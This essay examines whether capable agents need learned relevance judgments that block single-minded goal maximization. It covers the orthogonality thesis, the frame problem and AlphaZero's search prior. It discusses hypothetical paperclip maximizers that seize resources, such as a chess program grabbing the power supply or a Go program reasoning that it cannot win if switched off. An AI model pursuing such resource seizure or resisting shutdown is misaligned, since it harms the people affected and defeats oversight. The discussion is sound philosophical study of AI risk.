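# Must capable agents rely on learned judgments of relevance that constrain single-minded maximization?

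## The argument from relevance and the terms it uses

The argument from relevance concerns whether a highly capable agent, artificial or otherwise, could devote itself entirely to one goal. No agent can think through everything it might do, so something has to select the few possibilities it considers. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that whatever does the selecting brings its own values into the agent's thinking, which would make a capable agent that cares about only one thing implausible. Others reply that the selection either serves the agent's goal or is itself a further goal. The dispute bears on a long-standing worry that a very capable AI system with a badly chosen goal would pursue it at everyone else's expense.

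The usual example is a paperclip maximizer, an AI agent that a company builds and instructs to make as many paperclips as possible. The agent could negotiate a better wire contract, add a night shift or redesign the bending machine. It could also melt down the local railway for steel, bribe a rival's customers, train birds to collect scrap metal or write a poem about stationery. Most of the plans on the second list would never occur to a human factory manager, so the manager would not have to reject them. The question is which of these plans the agent would consider.

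An option is a course of action that an agent represents as something it could do, so the magpies are not an option for a manager who has never thought of them. The consideration set is the few options the agent evaluates before choosing. An option prior is a learned tendency that makes some options more likely than others to enter the consideration set, and researchers often write it as a probability distribution. An option prior is one kind of relevance judgment, which is any process, explicit or not, that determines which facts or options an agent processes at all. Single-minded maximization means choosing whatever best serves one fixed goal, which no other concern can outweigh.

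### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the opposing view its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point stands for a possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. A brilliant agent might want nothing except more paperclips, or an accurate count of the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

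Whether such an agent is possible is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to build one. Bostrom notes in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing. Elsewhere in the same paper he leans towards a claim about practice, writing that an AI with a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for moving from the modest claim about possibility to a far stronger one, that we should expect almost no relation between a system's intelligence and its goals.

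Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, also treats the thesis as a claim about which agent designs are possible, not which ones researchers would want to build. In its weak form, the thesis holds that making paperclips is a problem an agent can solve, so some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond working out how to get them. In the supporting thought experiment, aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble reasoning about how to earn the money, and they would not forget to eat in the meantime. According to the entry, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason at least as well.

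Researchers disagree about how efficient such an agent would have to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the entry's main author, says in the comments beneath it that he counts the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could reach, say, 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with equal resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap must approach zero as systems become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high under either standard.

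The argument from relevance concerns agents with limits, because efficiency only matters to them. Arbital notes that theorists can already write down formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that work with any goal, but no real agent has unlimited computing power. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) points out that perfect rationality in a complex environment is computationally intractable, so at realistic levels of intelligence the orthogonality thesis has to be a claim about agents that take shortcuts. Such agents need some way to decide which shortcuts to take.

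### Four premises and a conclusion

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The actions open to an agent far outnumber those that any agent can evaluate.
2. A capable agent therefore needs learned relevance judgments to settle what it considers.
3. These judgments carry values that do not derive from the agent's final goal.
4. Those values stop any one goal from overriding everything else.

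The conclusion is that a capable single-minded maximizer is implausible.

The clearest recent statement of the argument is *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) by Heylighen, who works on evolution and cognition at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Heylighen supports the first premise by counting possibilities. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives 30^60 or roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences of play. A computer that had checked a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 10^53 of them. A 500-word reply, with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10,000^500 or 10^2000 forms. Heylighen calls the vocabulary figure low, since language models commonly distinguish ten times as many word-pieces, which would raise the total to 10^2500. Chess and text have a fixed set of moves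 and words, but there is no limit to what might happen next in the world of objects and people, and Heylighen regards the number of sequences that could matter there as effectively unbounded.

Even faster hardware does not make exhaustive search feasible at these sizes, so the agent has to leave nearly every plan unexamined. It must do this without knowing how those plans would have turned out, because finding out would require examining them. This is the frame problem in its broad sense, the difficulty of finding what is relevant without examining everything.

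Most of the philosophical argument is in the step from the second premise to the third. A goal such as "more paperclips" can be used to rank two completed plans by their yield, but not to decide which half-formed idea deserves more thought. Heylighen illustrates this with hill-climbing, a search method that repeatedly moves to whichever neighbouring possibility looks better than the present one. Hill-climbing works only if the agent can estimate at each step whether it is heading in a good direction. Heylighen argues that the agent therefore needs a value system for judging local steps in their context as well as final results.

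In living things, evolution produced this system as a set of separate mechanisms. Heylighen borrows the term "vicarious selector" from the psychologist Donald Campbell for any internal mechanism that rejects bad actions before they cause harm. For example, the bitter taste of a poisonous berry makes an animal spit it out before the poison can kill it. Pain, fear, curiosity and social norms play similar roles at different scales and over different periods. In Heylighen's account, nothing combines their evaluations into a single score. They also shape what an animal notices, as vision does when it picks out dangers and opportunities and passes over the neutral background. Heylighen describes values as relevance filters in this sense.

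Heylighen defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, or criteria by which an agent consistently ranks some options above others. Under that definition, any filter that favours some options carries values more or less automatically. So the part of the third premise that could be false is its claim that these preferences have a source other than the final goal.

Heylighen supports the fourth premise by appealing to disagreement among the selectors. A hungry person eats without restraint, then an hour later remembers wanting to lose weight. A hunter creeping towards prey hears a twig crack, and fear, until then outweighed, turns the approach into an escape. Other criteria tend to moderate a solution that looks excellent by one. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as a source of robustness and expects something similar of language models, which learn their sense of relevance from human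 writing. On this view, the overall goal does not by itself determine the steps towards it, because each step has to look plausible in its context by many standards at once.

Heylighen predicts that if a developer forced a system to ignore every consideration except its one measure of success, the system would lose flexibility, exploit loopholes in the measure, and shut out lines of thought that might have helped with the goal. The objection Heylighen considers most fundamental is that the frame problem would return, because the system would have discarded the goal-independent selectors that kept its search small.

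Heylighen's example is a paperclip maximizer that tries to remove every obstacle to its plans. The obstacles are endless and include hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots, blackouts, software bugs and nesting birds. Each one requires its own list of remedies, and the remedies interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal, for example, prevents termite damage but introduces rust. Heylighen concludes that an agent so obsessed with its utility function, the formal measure of what it is trying to achieve, would be astronomically unlikely to acquire the powers that make the paperclip story frightening. This conclusion is about what could work in practice, so it leaves Bostrom's claim about logical possibility mostly unaffected. It does conflict with the strong form of the thesis, which holds that having a single goal doesn't make an agent any less efficient.

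### The reply

An earlier objection also relied on relevance, and much of the reply derives from the answer it received. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) considered a chess computer that realises it would win more often with more electricity, and so sets about seizing the power supply. To do this, it must step outside the frame of the chessboard and see that power stations are relevant to chess. Müller and Cannon asked why such a system would not also see the relevance of reflecting on its own goals. They imagined a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go. "The line seems to be arbitrary," they wrote. In their account, a capable agent could arrive at better values by widening its view, whereas for Heylighen the values are at work before any deliberate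 reflection begins.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answered that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could reflect on its goal, but would judge any alternative by how many paperclips adopting it would produce. Asked whether it should switch to preserving ecosystems, it would work out which choice leads to more paperclips and usually keep its current goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had once suggested to Häggström that such an intelligent machine would surely rise above this narrow outlook and adopt the worthier goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would show that its goal had never been paperclip maximization, but something like "make paperclips until a worthier aim turns up, then pursue that".

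One can apply this reasoning to relevance too, where it becomes a dilemma about where the filter came from. Suppose first that the agent learned its relevance judgments in service of its goal. Over years of practice it has found that attending to wire prices yields paperclips and attending to sonnets does not. Such a filter narrows the search in ways that serve the goal, so it seems not to constrain the agent's pursuit of it. Arbital has a parallel argument about curiosity. If, as a critic may say, an agent with no love of knowledge for its own sake would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind more inquisitive rivals, then studying electromagnetism is a better policy for making paperclips. An agent at least as good as the critic at judging such policies would therefore study it for the sake of the paperclips. The entry concedes that an efficient agent must choose which experiments to run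 and which questions deserve computing time, and that this choice "seems to invoke some ordering". To account for the ordering, it looks to instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. The agent's goal would then determine the ordering, because the agent would rank experiments and questions by how useful they are for that goal.

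The filter could instead come from another source, such as human texts or an earlier training task. If it makes the agent decline the railway plan even though melting the track would yield more paperclips, then the agent cares about something besides paperclips, regardless of its instructions. It has at least two goals and so occupies a different point on Bostrom's graph, which doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis.

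Someone who accepts Heylighen's argument has a reply to both halves of the dilemma. On the first, a filter that an agent learned for the sake of its goal can still fit past conditions better than present ones, and may steer the agent away from a plan that would now serve the goal very well. On the second, they can agree completely, because if all capable agents turn out to have more goals than the one in their instructions, the single-minded maximizer is as implausible as Heylighen claimed. Häggström's point settles what to call such an agent, but not how common such agents are or whether a capable agent could do without the extra goals.

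### What it means to constrain a goal

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "constrain", which can mean limiting what an agent finds, what it chooses or what it wants. Suppose the paperclip agent could gain 10,000 extra paperclips from the new wire contract, 20,000 from the night shift, or 5 million from melting down the railway.

A limit on what the agent finds keeps the railway plan out of the consideration set, so the agent compares the contract with the night shift and picks the night shift. Its ranking of outcomes has not changed, so if an employee mentions the railway, the plan enters the set and the agent chooses it. The agent could also find the plan through persistence alone. If each new idea has a one-in-a-million chance of being the railway plan, independently of the others, then an agent that generates a million ideas has about a 63% chance of finding it.

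A limit on what the agent chooses applies later, after the agent has seen that the railway plan would produce the most paperclips. The agent still rejects the plan because of a fixed rule or a learned aversion. Such an agent need not care about railways. It would be indifferent if a rival melted down the track, and it might well accept an engineer's offer to delete the rule.

When the limit lies in what the agent wants, the agent gives the railway some weight in ranking outcomes. It also turns down the plan, but it would give up some paperclips to protect the track from others, and it would have a reason to refuse the engineer's offer.

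Heylighen's paper contains all of these ideas. The selectors filter out most steps in advance, which limits what an agent can find. They hold extreme solutions in check, which sounds like a limit on what it chooses. They also represent competing concerns, which are things the agent wants. A related essay, The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), goes further on this last point. It argues that rational agents have no final goals and instead follow practices, such as mathematics or friendship, whose standards apply to the means as well as the ends. Taking over the planet to get more computing power for mathematics would plausibly fall outside the natural boundaries of mathematics as a practice, although the essay calls the issue nuanced.

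A limit on which options an agent finds is not enough for the argument's conclusion. An agent that knows only of the contract and the night shift, and chooses between them solely by which makes more paperclips, still meets the definition of a single-minded maximizer. To rule out such agents, the fourth premise needs relevance judgments to affect how the agent chooses or what it wants. A defender could make the weaker claim that, for the people who use the trains, an agent that never thinks of the railway plan is as good as one that values railways. That holds as long as the plan stays out of the consideration set.

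## The frame problem and what it requires of a planner

Heylighen uses the frame problem to argue that a single-minded maximizer would be helpless. The name refers both to the original technical problem in logic, which researchers have largely solved, and to the broad problem of relevance. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophers' versions as only superficially related to the original. Still, they all start from the observation that a reasoner has to leave most things out of its calculations, and that it is surprisingly hard to say how.

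### The problem in logic

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that could prove a plan would work. Their example was a person who looks up a telephone number, dials it and starts a conversation. They could not complete the proof, because nothing in the premises guaranteed that the person still had a telephone after looking in the directory. They had to add this as a premise, and a longer plan would need many more like it.

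The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with an object that someone paints and then moves. To extend the example, suppose a robot can paint, move or open a box, and one axiom gives the effect of each action. The box starts out red and in the house. The robot paints it blue, then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the box is now blue and in the garden, but the axioms entail only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving the box changed its colour.

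To close that gap, a programmer has to add six frame axioms for the box, each stating that a given action leaves a given property unchanged.

| Action | Colour | Position | Lid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | effect axiom | frame axiom | frame axiom |
| Move | frame axiom | effect axiom | frame axiom |
| Open | frame axiom | frame axiom | effect axiom |

Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, a domain with M actions and N properties requires almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions, 1,000 properties and two effects per action, it would need 200 effect axioms and 99,800 frame axioms.

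The obvious remedy is a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they changed. With this rule, a planner can conclude that a box keeps its color when a robot moves it, but it must withdraw that conclusion if it learns that the robot moved the box into a vat of paint. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

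These logics could not always rule out implausible outcomes. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. A logic that simply minimizes unexpected changes allows the natural story, in which the victim dies, but it equally allows one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives, because each story contains one departure from the default.

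Later systems avoid this, for example by using a single axiom for each property. Under such an axiom, the box is blue after an action if and only if either the action turned it blue or it was already blue and the action did not change that. The robot then needs three axioms for its box, and the larger domain needs 1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the technical problem is more or less solved.

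The solution assumes that somebody has already chosen which properties to track. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point with an invented property. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on, so anyone who flips the switch changes every particle in the universe. A reasoner that tracked fridgeons could hardly assume that most actions leave most things unchanged. The logic doesn't explain why sensible reasoners ignore them.

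### The robots and the bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first robot, R1, has a spare battery in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, sees the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

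Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. The bomb explodes after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and while it is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The designers teach the next robot, R2D1, to label implications as relevant or irrelevant. They find it sitting outside the room and shout at it to do something. It replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications and lists each one as soon as it finds it, and then the bomb goes off.

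R2D1 judges relevance correctly but too late, since it has to derive each implication before it can dismiss it. Dennett explains the problem with a point from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that adding axioms in a classical logic never removes conclusions. Axioms about relevance would therefore leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add more theorems about their irrelevance. A planner needs to ignore most of what it knows without checking it first.

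More knowledge would not help either. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the right probability for every effect of its action. It assigns 0.7864 to the wheels making a noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. It still has to find the probability about the bomb among all the others.

All three robots think of pulling out the wagon straight away, and their only trouble is foreseeing the consequences. The argument from relevance, by contrast, begins with the number of possible actions. In *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, Ransom separates these issues using a distinction from the philosopher Michael Wheeler. Within a known context, an agent has to settle which actions are worth considering and which of their consequences matter. It also has to recognise which context it is in. Ransom compares recognising the context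 to the task of a student who has memorised many formulas and must work out which one, if any, applies to a real situation.

A puzzle that Dennett quotes from McCarthy shows that no list of exclusions could be long enough to rule out every irrelevant action. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. The bridge is a silly suggestion only for someone solving the puzzle, since a traveller who wanted to cross the river would be glad to hear of it.

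### Three claims in one

Fodor gave a more general reason for thinking the problem hard. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) starts by contrasting thought with reflex. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even if you are sure the friend would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. A chess move, by contrast, depends on the player's beliefs about the position and the opponent, and on whether the player wants to win. Fodor held that the higher a mental process is, the more it combines information from seemingly unrelated areas, as scientific discovery does. Elsewhere he concluded that when someone works out what an action will change, anything could be relevant.

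Steven Pinker illustrates the idea in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), while attacking Fodor. Someone's definition of art might depend on whether art is universal, which might depend on how old it is, which might depend on the carbon dating of cave paintings. A discovery about radioactive decay could then change that definition.

People who appeal to the frame problem tend to treat three separate claims as one: that an agent cannot evaluate everything, that local rules cannot compute relevance, and that only something that cares can tell what is relevant. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

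Exhaustive evaluation is almost certainly infeasible, because facts can matter in combination even when none of them matters alone. Ransom repeats Darwin's observation that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although soup and beards are not. Separate facts can be searched quickly, as when a web search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page among billions that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". But there are far more combinations of facts than facts. Suppose an agent has a million beliefs and can check a billion items a second. It can check every belief individually in a thousandth of a second and every pair in about eight minutes, but every group of three would take about five years. Even then, it wouldn't have worked out what each group implied for any plan.

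The claim about local rules is much more doubtful. A local rule uses only the items it is applied to, as when a program matches the form of one sentence. Fodor argued that such rules can't capture relevance, because the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Pinker found the example unconvincing, since even a very simple program could check the wind before sailing but not before driving.

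Pinker's better reply describes a large network of nodes, each representing a possible state of affairs. Links between nodes raise the confidence of compatible ones and lower that of incompatible ones. Each node responds only to its neighbours, but the whole network settles into a consistent interpretation, much as a soap film forms the smallest surface through local forces alone. Such a network can also retrieve distant knowledge by its content. For example, the fact that mercury is liquid can remind a person of water, which is liquid only at some temperatures, and the person can then infer that mercury might freeze too.

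Fodor answered the suggestion that people get by on such approximations by arguing that choosing a rule of thumb may take as much wide-ranging judgment as the original question. Someone who can't tell whether to invest in potato futures might take Jones's advice, but how far to trust Jones depends on who Jones is and whether the subject is money. Pinker replied that Fodor was assuming people choose reliably, when in fact many invest on the word of a brother-in-law or a confident-sounding stranger on the telephone.

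Pinker makes the stronger case in this exchange, although the links in the networks still have to be set somehow. He adds that the mind needs specialised domains to limit inference, so that people wonder about a rock's shape but never about its opinions. These domains are themselves relevance judgments. Carruthers (2003), in *On Fodor's Problem*, likewise argues that nothing in principle prevents a mind made of specialised parts from solving the problem, but he admits that a detailed solution would require a working model of the whole mind.

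Even if Fodor were right that no computation can track relevance, that would do little to support the argument from relevance, because the limit would apply to every computer, however many goals it has. The argument needs values to supply something that a single-minded agent lacks, so it depends mostly on the claim about caring.

### From relevance to caring

Relevance requires an aim in a weak sense. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, but the bare shelf underneath matters more if it is cleaning the cupboard. In each case, a single aim is enough to determine what is relevant. Relevance would support the third premise only if it depended on concerns that do not come from the agent's task.

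Ronald de Sousa, a philosopher of emotion, came close to saying so in 1987. De Sousa asked how people can know that a memory is irrelevant without first retrieving it. Logic determines what follows from a thought but not which thought to have next. De Sousa proposed that emotions fill this gap by controlling what stands out and gets attention. De Sousa's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Othello as an example. Iago draws Othello's attention to a friendship and a lost handkerchief but leaves the conclusions unstated. Once Othello is jealous, he finds inferences compelling that would never have occurred to him before. Those inferences are false, so emotion can narrow a search very effectively but to the wrong place.

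Majeed's *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* links salience to value most clearly. Emotions feel good or bad, and so they present their objects as good or bad. People attend to whatever an emotion marks as good or bad and neglect the rest. De Sousa had added that emotions work by shutting out some of what a person knows, as perception does when an optical illusion persists after someone has measured the lines. Majeed argues that emotions can steer attention without shutting knowledge out, but that shutting it out requires less processing, is sometimes faster, and stops the person's knowledge from overriding the result.

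That last effect comes closest to supporting the argument from relevance. If fear keeps a person's attention on certain options, whatever else they know, then simply having a main goal isn't enough to switch it off. Majeed points out that the same feature explains why emotions sometimes interfere with reasoning. If so, a designer might reasonably regard it as a defect to remove.

Ransom doubts that emotions can explain relevance, because the right emotion depends on the context. A knife that is useful at supper is terrifying in an alley, and an exam feels different to someone who has studied than to someone who hasn't. The person must therefore have somehow recognised the context before the right emotion could arise. A rabbit may fear hawks in every situation, but few things have such a constant meaning for people, and fleeing a hawk involves no planning. Ransom accepts that emotions probably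 help once the context is clear. The best-known evidence for that comes from Antonio Damasio's patients with frontal brain damage, whom a later section discusses.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, thought the whole approach mistaken. A program that uses the context to pick out relevant features must first recognise the context by its features, and it needs a broader context to determine which of those count. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) reports that he traced the problem to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. In Dreyfus's alternative, which draws on Martin Heidegger, skilled people are already at home in a situation, and past experience has shaped their readiness to respond to it. They don't first meet neutral facts and then assign them significance. When something is unfamiliar,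 they can step back and use their background familiarity with how things behave to work out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that Dreyfus never explains how they do this.

Dreyfus gives good grounds for thinking that judgments of relevance rest more on experience than on explicit rules, which supports the word "learned" in the second premise. It is much less clear that he shows where the values come from, since an agent could gain that experience while practising a single activity.

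In 2012, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues extended the argument under the name "relevance realization". They argued that there can be no scientific theory of relevant things as such, because relevant things have nothing in common except being relevant to someone at some moment. No one trait makes every organism fit either, but Darwin could still explain how organisms become fitter. Vervaeke and colleagues proposed that cognition adjusts what counts as relevant through opposing tendencies, such as exploring and exploiting what already works, or focusing on one thing and spreading attention over several.

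Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) connected relevance realization to being alive. They argued that an algorithm works in a small world, where someone has already defined the problem, while an organism lives in a large world, where it must first turn a vague predicament into a definite problem. It can do this because it has to keep itself alive, so things can be good or bad for it. On this account, relevance realization is not a computation, and a machine that only runs algorithms doesn't have it.

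If they are right, no digital agent could cope with the open world, whether it maximized paperclips or had humane and varied values. But if everything that matters to an organism matters because the organism must maintain itself, then its relevance judgments also trace back to one concern. The opposing tendencies don't change this, because an agent that wants only paperclips also has to divide its time between looking for new methods and using the ones it knows, and it could choose the division that yields more paperclips. Jaeger and colleagues argue that relevance needs something at stake for the agent, but it does not follow that several independent things must be at stake.

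### Settling for good enough

Some researchers think that rules of thumb solve the problem well enough. As Ransom describes their position, simple heuristics avoid a long search and return an answer that is usually adequate. They sometimes miss the best answer, but they let the agent act in time. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain how anyone decides what a heuristic should consider.

The objection has more force when a designer must write the boundary down than when trial and error sets it, because trial and error doesn't require anyone to work out in advance what is relevant. Evolution eliminated animals that attended to the wrong things, and a learning system can drop habits of attention that lead to failure. But neither process guarantees a good boundary for a situation unlike any in the past. Dennett saw this weakness in programs that relied on stored stereotypes of everyday situations.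 They did well until events departed from the stereotype, and then, like insects, they carried on with routines that no longer made sense until a designer patched them.

People are better at recovering, but they don't have the powers Fodor credited them with. His favourite examples came from the history of science, and Pinker pointed out that those achievements took thousands of researchers, working over centuries and discarding each other's mistakes. One person using common sense has a few seconds. Dennett likewise remarked that people who have carefully planned to move a piano often run into an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suspected that people stay out of trouble more by checking their progress and remembering stories about fools than by planning well.

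This matters for the argument from relevance because Heylighen contrasts living things, which cope with the frame problem, with a maximizer that it would cripple. If living things cope by using fallible shortcuts, a fair comparison gives the maximizer fallible shortcuts too. It would then sometimes overlook rust or termites, as a human factory manager does, but it could still care only about paperclips. A defender of Heylighen would have to show that shortcuts learned in pursuit of one goal must be worse than those of a creature with many, which doesn't follow from the frame problem.

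Some judgments of relevance have little to do with wanting things. Ransom observes that the frame problem affects belief as well as action, because someone trying to find out what is true must decide which evidence to consult. A detective who wants only to know who committed a crime has to ignore almost every fact about the house where it happened. The detective's sense of what matters may draw on many past cases, but the detective can still use it to answer that one question.

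### Whether neural networks escape the problem

The frame problem arose for programs that store their knowledge as explicit sentences. Large neural networks store theirs in numerical weights, so they avoid the original version. A language model that reads about someone carrying a red box into the garden needs no axiom stating that the box stays red. But some philosophers have argued that the wider problem arises for networks too.

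The standard design handles text already in the model's input almost by brute force. A mechanism called attention compares each word-piece with all the earlier ones and weights them by how much each should affect the result. A text of 100,000 word-pieces involves about five billion comparisons each time the mechanism runs. This is practical because the comparisons are simple and run largely in parallel, so the model can process all of the text while giving most of it very little weight.

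This does not extend to everything that might matter. An AI agent with access to a large archive still has to decide which files to open, and it can write out only a few of the possible plans. It makes both choices using judgments of relevance learned in training. In that sense, networks have moved the problem to training, which now does the work that classical programmers tried to do with rules. Dennett complained in 1984 that nobody had a workable idea of how past experience might guide the writing of new scripts. Training a network on a vast body of text is one workable way to do this, and that is real progress, although it gives no assurance about situations that the text does not prepare the network for.

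Heylighen argues that language models have no drive of their own, no body to protect and no capacity for suffering, and that their goals come from the user's request. He also holds that they can focus on what is relevant because they absorbed human values along with human knowledge. If both points are correct, a system can judge relevance well without the kind of caring that Jaeger and colleagues consider necessary.

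Heylighen could reply that the models learned their sense of relevance from people who do care. That would explain where the judgments came from, but not how they affect a system that has them. Knowing what frightens people can help someone scare them as well as reassure them. We would have to look at a model's behaviour to find out whether the learned judgments also make it reluctant to take some of the actions it identifies, because a general argument about relevance can't establish that.

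### What the premises gain

The frame problem gives the first premise more than enough support. An agent has more possible actions than it can evaluate, and evaluating even one could go on forever unless something limits the consequences it considers. Fodor called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem."

The second premise is also well supported, with a qualification about learning. Something must limit what an agent considers before it starts deliberating, as the R2D1 example shows. A designer could in principle build this in, and Dennett thought the distinction between innate and learned knowledge mattered less than people suppose. But hand-written stereotypes failed in unfamiliar conditions, so an agent in an open-ended world will almost certainly need to learn much of what it treats as relevant.

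The third premise does not follow from the other two. The best case for it may be Heylighen's point that an agent must judge its steps before it sees the final result. An agent whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips fifty years from now needs a nearer standard of success until then, and it could come to pursue that standard for its own sake. But the standard could also remain an estimate of eventual paperclips, which the agent revises whenever it learns more. Programs that play chess and Go face a smaller version of this problem, since they learn whether they have won only when the game is over.

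## Learned priors in search and game-playing programs

A chess program needs a way to choose which moves to examine and to estimate how good each one is before the game's result is known. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to do both by playing against itself, using only the rules and the results of its games. Its rule for choosing what to examine is a one-line formula, so we can work out exactly how an option prior affects a decision.

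### Tree search

Programmers picture a game as a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch leading to a new position with branches of its own. The classical method, minimax, looks a certain number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each player will choose the move that is best for them. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains that minimax programs tried every move because a harmless-looking move can begin a deep attack. With 30 moves available at each turn, looking eight moves ahead means scoring 30^8, or about 656 billion, positions.

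Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, searches selectively instead of trying every move. It builds the tree through many short simulations. Each one starts at the root and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The program evaluates that position, adds it to the tree, and updates the average score of every move along the path. Plaat, who was used to minimax, recalls being shocked that a method could deliberately miss moves and still play Go much better.

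In AlphaZero, a neural network guides the simulations. For any position, one part of the network, called the policy network, produces a probability for each move, and another part, called the value network, estimates the game's result. The move probabilities are an option prior.

### The selection rule

At each position in a simulation, AlphaZero follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

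- s is the position and a is a move available in it.
- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move a, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives to move a.
- N(s) is the number of times the search has chosen a move from position s, and N(s,a) is the number of times it chose move a.
- c is a constant that sets how much the second half of the formula counts.

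The first half favours moves that have done well so far. The second half favours moves to which the network assigns high probability. It shrinks for a move each time the search tries that move, and slowly grows while the search tries others. The program does not revise P as evidence comes in during the search, so P is not a "prior" in the usual statistical sense, as Grill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*.

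Suppose move A has a prior of 0.99, and every simulation through it returns a value of 0.5. Move B is much better, with a true value of 0.8, but its prior is only 0.01. Let c be 1.5. The program scores unvisited moves as 0, as in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019).

| Simulations so far | Score of A | Score of B | Next simulation |
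|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.647 | 0.150 | A |
| 800 | 0.552 | 0.424 | A |
| 1,302 | 0.541 | 0.541 | B, by a hair |
| 1,303 | 0.541 | 1.071 | B |

The program first tries B after about 1,300 simulations. It immediately finds that B is good and gives B every simulation until the total reaches about 69,000. But in matches AlphaZero plays the move it has examined most often, and B overtakes A on that count only after about 2,600 simulations. So with 800 simulations the program never tries B, with 2,000 it still plays A despite having found that B is better, and with 3,000 it plays B.

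Grill and colleagues regard that lag as a flaw and proposed a formula that bases the choice directly on the values. After 1,400 simulations in this example, B has only 7% of the visits, but their formula would already give it a probability of about 87%.

The delay depends heavily on the size of the prior. If B's prior were 0.001, a tenth as large, the program would first try B after about 113,000 simulations, nearly a hundred times as many. The delay also depends on the pessimistic score given to unvisited moves. With the original prior, if the program had scored B as equal to A until trying it, it would have tried B after about 100 simulations.

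### Fading and lasting priors

In this example, the prior's influence shrinks as the agent searches longer. Grill and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's search behaves roughly as if it maximized value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty's weight falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so running a hundred times as many simulations reduces the weight to about a tenth. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this kind of search approaches the best possible choice as the number of simulations grows without limit.

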